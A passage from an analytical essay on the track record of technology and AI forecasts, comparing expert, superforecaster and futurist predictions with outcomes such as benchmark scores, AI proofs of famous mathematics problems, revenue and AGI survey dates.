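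The earlier project had checked about 310 forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports that only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts from numerical trends were the most accurate about dates, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to name something that eventually happened. Coulom's case fits this well, since he and his colleagues were sure that computers would win, but a straight line through the handicaps came closer to the date.

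Under the strict scoring rule, a forecast succeeded only if the predicted date was off, in either direction, by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. A ten-year forecast made in 2014, for example, would succeed only if the event happened between 2021 and 2027. Of forecasts for up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39 percent succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more.

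Even a perfect forecaster would do badly by this rule if the hazard were constant. For a correct median of ten years, the chance that the event falls between seven and thirteen years is (1/2)^0.7 − (1/2)^1.3, or about 21 percent. The result is the same for any other median because the window grows in proportion to it. The long-range forecasters, at 14 percent, did somewhat worse than this ideal. The shorter-range ones did better, presumably because many of their subjects developed more steadily than a constant hazard implies.

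Mullins later repeated the exercise for long-range forecasts alone, at the request of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) draws 769 forecasts, all for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and United Nations reports. The forecasts covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins could verify 435 of them and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. This time, distance into the future made no significant difference to accuracy.

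Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to place an event too late as too early. This is the most direct evidence on whether experts generally underestimate the speed of technology, and it does not suggest that they do. It may even undercount the forecasts that were too early. Mullins measured errors in years by comparing the predicted date with the actual date, which excludes events that have never happened, and many of the excluded forecasts would have counted as too early.

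Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the equipment armies would have by 2020 from four works of analysis or journalism and one adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit for near misses, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. In 2025 Kott and Perconti restated the result in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* as evidence that long-range forecasts can guide military research.

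Kott and Perconti's scoring could not have detected an error like Coulom's. They counted a forecast as true if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived twenty years early. Under that rule, "a computer will win by 2024" would have been a complete success. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into a plain "will". A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that they looked only at technologies somebody had predicted, so a breakthrough that every forecaster missed does not appear among the 81.

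### The futurists

Other reviews have examined forecasts by people known for writing about the future. The best-documented case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. A panel of technologists surveyed for Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, although about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, took "very likely" to mean 90 to 95 percent and concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident.

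Karnofsky draws a milder lesson from the same figures in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He argues that people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right, and look foolish because they sounded so certain. Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who had not been chosen for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions, and Karnofsky counted only those that looked at least thirty years ahead. The scorers also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time.

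By that measure, Clarke got 58 percent of his difficult predictions right, Asimov 48 percent and Heinlein 6 percent. Arb assigned the author's average distance to the many predictions that had no date, so the results are weak evidence about timing.

Luu reached a far harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and excluded several whose predictions were too vague to score. The most accurate of the rest was right 10 percent of the time. Most of the misses were predictions of too much progress too soon, such as ocean colonies well before 2000 or lifespans that would soon grow by more than a year every year.

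| Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Event within 30% of the interval | 38–39% |
| Technology, 11 years or more (Fye and colleagues) | The same | 14% |
| 81 military forecasts for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | Technology exists by 2020; partial credit | 76% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | Panel calls it good and timely | Under 50% |
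| Clarke, 277 predictions (Karnofsky) | Correct; unclear cases left out | 47% |
| Asimov, 52 predictions (Karnofsky) | The same | 44% |
| Heinlein, 60 predictions (Karnofsky) | The same | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon (Luu) | Correct as written | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil (Luu) | The same | 7% |
| Michio Kaku (Luu) | The same | 3% |

These rates differ at least as much because of the scoring as because of the forecasters. For example, an admirer of Kurzweil rated him 86 percent accurate, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that the admirer had cited and got 7 percent. A separate project described by Karnofsky scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and found about as many true or nearly true as false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

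Asimov's success rate falls from 44 to 35 percent if the unclear cases count as misses instead of being left out. By contrast, Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. That record is weak evidence of whether he would recognise a breakthrough in advance.

Muehlhauser concluded that one can learn very little from past exercises in long-range forecasting. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Hardly any came with probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. They also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that Mullins and Fye used as one. These objections apply to good results as much as to bad ones.

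The direction of the errors is a little clearer than their size. The systematic studies of technology found no bias towards early or late dates, and the futurists tended to give dates that were too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal summary of one reader's impressions, suggests that respectable opinion badly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge possibility better but expect everything too soon. That would fit both Fermi and the futurists, but not Coulom, who was sure that a computer would win and still placed the date too late. None of the collections supports the general claim that experts put breakthroughs too far in the future.

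### What selection cannot explain away

Choosing examples because the experts were wrong weakens any argument about how often experts are surprised. But one exception is enough to refute the claim that leading experts would always see a breakthrough coming, even if somebody searched a century of forecasts to find it.

Coulom is a good exception, and his later doubts are stronger evidence than his earlier ten-year forecast. In December 2015, three months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he knew about the new networks and still thought an early win over the top players unlikely. A wide range around a median forecast can't explain that misjudgment. Fermi is a weaker exception, because the breakthrough was almost four years away when he doubted it, and he could see it coming by the summer of 1942.

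Someone who relies on experts can still make a weaker claim, such as that experts usually see a breakthrough coming, or that at least one of them will. Neither Coulom's case nor Fermi's refutes these claims, and Michael Bowling's forecast of five years at most gives some support to the second. To test them, a researcher would first have to list breakthroughs without regard to who had been surprised, and then look up what the leading people in each field had said a year or two before.

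## Forecasts of AI progress compared with results, 2016 to 2026

Fermi and Coulom became examples because their forecasts were wrong, so their cases can't show how often experts misjudge breakthroughs. Surveys with questions fixed in advance avoid this selection bias, and AI researchers have been answering them since 2016. Enough of the forecast events have now happened to show that experts, like Coulom, have mostly expected advances in AI capabilities too late, above all in mathematics. However, several well-known forecasts put AGI and AI's wider effects too early.

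### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. About one in five replied, 352 in all. Scott Alexander compared their median dates with events for Asterisk in 2023 and found them about right overall, with equal numbers too early and too late. The six milestones that AI reached early all had a median date of 2026 and came four or five years before it. They included transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple Python programs. The forecasts that proved too early included AI handling phone banking by 2022 and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020.

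Alexander could score a forecast only if the milestone had happened or its date had passed, so the most distant forecasts did not affect his results. In one of these, the researchers' median date for AI to prove new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066. AI was doing this by 2026, about forty years earlier, which made the error far larger than any Alexander had been able to count.

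In the summer of 2022 Grace put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of whom had not answered them before. By the time Alexander checked, nine of the milestones had happened, all before the median date the researchers had forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a ten percent chance of happening so early. Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered, so they may have assumed that the questions meant something harder. Five others are a fairer test, because OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey ended and the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. But since a single program met all five, they are closer to one surprise than to five.

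Alexander suspects that many researchers were choosing an interval that sounded reasonable. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, harder ones five to ten years away and the hardest about fifty. Those intervals suited 2016, but by 2022 the middle group of tasks was months away or already done. The typical median date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same interval. Coulom's "maybe ten years" may have come from the same habit, since he gave no calculation for it.

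A later survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven 21 months after the survey. If 2054 had been the correct median and the chance of success had been the same each year until a solution was found, the probability of a solution that early would have been about four percent.

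| Asked | Milestone | Median date | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| 2022 | High-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 |
| 2016 | Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 |
| 2016 | Theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | By 2026 |
| 2022 | Theorems fit for a top journal | 2037 | By 2026 |
| December 2024 | An open problem such as a Millennium one | About 2054 | September 2026 |

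Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers moved their forecast date for new theorems 29 years earlier, a larger change than for any other milestone. The revision was in the right direction but too small.

### The tournament of 2022

Grace's respondents knew AI but had no particular record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in AI and other fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers.

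In September 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes. They had been further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The table shows the chance each group had given to a result at least that good by then:

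| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuaLITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four results, though they also considered each one less likely than not. They gave the actual olympiad outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. That ratio is a little smaller than the five-to-one ratio between a fifty percent forecast of the chain reaction and Fermi's ten percent. The four results also have a common cause, since a better language model tends to improve on all of them.

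Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on world politics, where it is often accurate to assume that things will go on much as before. The same assumption probably made their AI forecasts worse. Their methods may still be useful for AI, because a cautious rule can be more accurate than bold guesses for years and then fail badly when progress speeds up.

Forecasters can protect themselves against a wrong central guess by giving a wide enough range. Someone who predicts 2032 but allows a one-in-five chance of success by 2024 has warned readers to be ready early, even if 2032 turns out to be badly wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, collected forecasts as ranges and found that people made them too narrow. The respondents to Grace's 2022 survey also gave ranges that were too narrow, and had mostly ruled out such early success.

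### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, a website called the AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers of the 421 respondents with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
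|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. On Cybench, a hacking test, several respondents hadn't extrapolated the earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on it, so they were forecasting the companies' public relations more than AI progress.

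The respondents were not typical. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AGI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. The half who expected it later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A person's date for AGI was therefore a poor guide to how well they would forecast the next year's benchmarks.

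Todd reviewed a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026, and judged the forecasts more harshly. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have forecast well.

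Todd included his own errors. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred experts and superforecasters. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but months earlier the AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40 percent for the end of 2025. Traders were also too cautious. In May 2026, trades listed on Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* implied a 20 to 23 percent chance of a score of at least 90 percent that year.

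Todd gives two reasons for his error. The first is that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. A low score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32. A forecaster who sees the step from 2 to 4 and adds two points each time will expect 10 percent when the score is 32. Doubling can't continue near the top of the scale, but FrontierMath scores were still far from the top when Todd made his forecast.

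Todd's second reason is that he, like Coulom, had to choose between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. He would have done better with the latest rate, but Coulom would have done better with the long-run average, so "trust the trend" is poor advice when a forecaster has two trends to choose from.

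A forecast from spring 2026 failed even faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete with an 80 percent success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that began on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to Todd, a model had passed three hours that same month. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The panel was in the same position as Coulom, who two months after Fan Hui's defeat doubted that a program would soon beat top players, except that this time the evidence became public within weeks.

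By then the superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Todd's ranking of the groups may therefore fit 2022 to 2025 better than 2026.

His long list of misses is also less damning than it looks. Most of the forecasts on it depended on whether the faster trend would last, so anyone who got that wrong would miss nearly all of them. In three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave. In the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

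### Mathematicians and the famous problems

The closest recent parallels to Coulom come from mathematics, where leading specialists publicly predicted how long it would take AI to solve famous problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next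 day with several checking programs.

Mathematicians compared these events with earlier human defeats at board games. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on Navier–Stokes, called the result on that problem a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares that proof with Move 37, a famous move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol.

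The mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, is the closest match for Coulom. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Like Coulom, Tao was a leader in his field, hedged his forecast, and made it shortly before the event, but his date was 24 years too late. If he meant 2050 as a median and assumed a constant yearly chance of a proof, he was giving about a three percent chance of one within a year.

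Tao had a reason to expect a long wait. In a March 2026 interview, he said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof is so long and rough that nobody yet knows whether it contains such an idea. If it does, Tao was right about the difficulty but wrong about how soon AI could deal with it; otherwise, he and many others misjudged what the problem required.

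There is some evidence that people misjudged the problem itself. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shown to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, the Riemann hypothesis was about to be proved in 2026 anyway, and anyone who expected it to remain unproved for decades was wrong about human mathematicians as well as about AI.

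In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write a number theory paper by itself at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He would pay $750 if he lost and collect $250 if he won, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. He conceded in early August 2026, after about 17 months, the same interval as between Coulom's forecast and Fan Hui's defeat.

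Litt conceded the bet before any AI-written paper had met its terms. He did so because of recent results, including ten that OpenAI had announced on 1 August, and because he expected such a paper very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that the models of 2025 already knew far more mathematics than any person but seemed to lack other abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with their existing strengths. A list of missing human skills in the style of Hubert Dreyfus would also have misled a Go forecaster, because AlphaGo didn't need to explain its moves or learn from a handful of games.

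 (Dreyfus was a philosopher who argued from the 1960s onwards that computers lacked the intuition people rely on.)

Litt's other explanation qualifies his concession. He had imagined that a model able to write one paper of that standard could write any such paper, and he now thinks this is plainly false.

In August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. For 2030 the medians were 20.4 percent for the experts and 20.5 percent for the superforecasters. The question is still open, and these forecasts may be less wrong than they look, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This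 process took seven years for the one problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture. A panelist who saw a 50 percent chance of a solution by 2028, and a 40 percent chance that the institute would then accept it by 2030, would have answered 20 percent without being badly wrong.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2 percent for 2027, because of the two-year rule, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Press reports later suggested that Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes. Hassabis's timing was right to within a few months, though OpenAI announced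 the solution first.

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). A solution counts only if an AI system works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result. The median forecast was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance of success before 2030.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | A problem of Millennium standing by about 2054 |
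| Hassabis | Early 2025 | A Millennium problem in perhaps a year and a half |
| Litt | March 2025 | Under 25% for an *Annals*-level paper by AI alone by 2030 |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | August–September 2025 | About 20% for an officially accepted solution by 2030 |
| Todd | Not stated | 7% for a Millennium problem by December 2027 |
| Superforecasters | After Navier–Stokes, 2026 | 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of the year |
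| Tao | 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, perhaps 2050 |

Todd calls his 7 percent "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, that judgment is too harsh, because under the two-year rule a solution published in 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027.

Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved by the end of the year, the same figure Fermi gave for the chain reaction. It was resolved before the year ended. Their forecast was less pessimistic than it sounds. If they answered with about three months of the year left, a steady 10 percent chance every three months implies a median wait of only about 20 months, far shorter than Tao's 24 years.

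Mathematicians also had more warning than Coulom did. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 results at once. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis places all the important zeros on a single line, while the weaker version only keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Human experts had worked through that proof, so by late October a mathematician could see that AI was making progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, Williams writes, many people were surprised that the full proof came so soon, and prediction markets had given it low odds.

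A few people had expected progress like this. Besides Hassabis and Besiroglu, Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". All three had a stake in AI, which gave listeners some reason to discount their forecasts, but doing so would have misled them in this case.

Some expectations in mathematics, like Fermi's, were about a fact instead of a date. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the tables of numbers, to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

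### Revenue, work and AGI

Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. The AI Digest's respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July.

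The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none, despite rapid gains on benchmarks and in sales.

Several prominent people expected more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five forecasts that had come due by September 2026, and only the olympiad gold medal came true. Besides Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the failures were:

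- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk: AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.

The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It also counts a forecast as a miss whether the event comes six months or sixty years late. Todd views company leaders more favourably because he looks at how late the events were. By his rule, a forecast for 2025 that comes true in 2026 is a small error. That defence works better for Amodei's forecast, which is about something measurable, than for Musk's, which depends on what "smarter" means.

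*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development, is the most detailed forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes about 16 to 18 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the leading company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

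Nobody can score forecasts of AGI fairly until it arrives, but surveys show how unstable the answers are. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median answers were 2061 and 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers. The date for every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for every occupation was 2116. The 69-year gap between these answers to nearly the same question is far larger than the error in Coulom's forecast.

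The thirteen-year change came after ChatGPT had reached five milestones years earlier than the researchers had predicted. It may show that they learned from the surprise, but it may also show that few of them had a firm view to begin with. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the median dates for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it comes this century. AI had just managed three-hour software tasks sooner than the same panel had predicted.

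Whether to bring those dates forward because of the Riemann hypothesis depends on how much proving theorems has in common with other work. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but he also thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Litt saw similar unevenness within mathematics. When he conceded his bet, he still thought the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".
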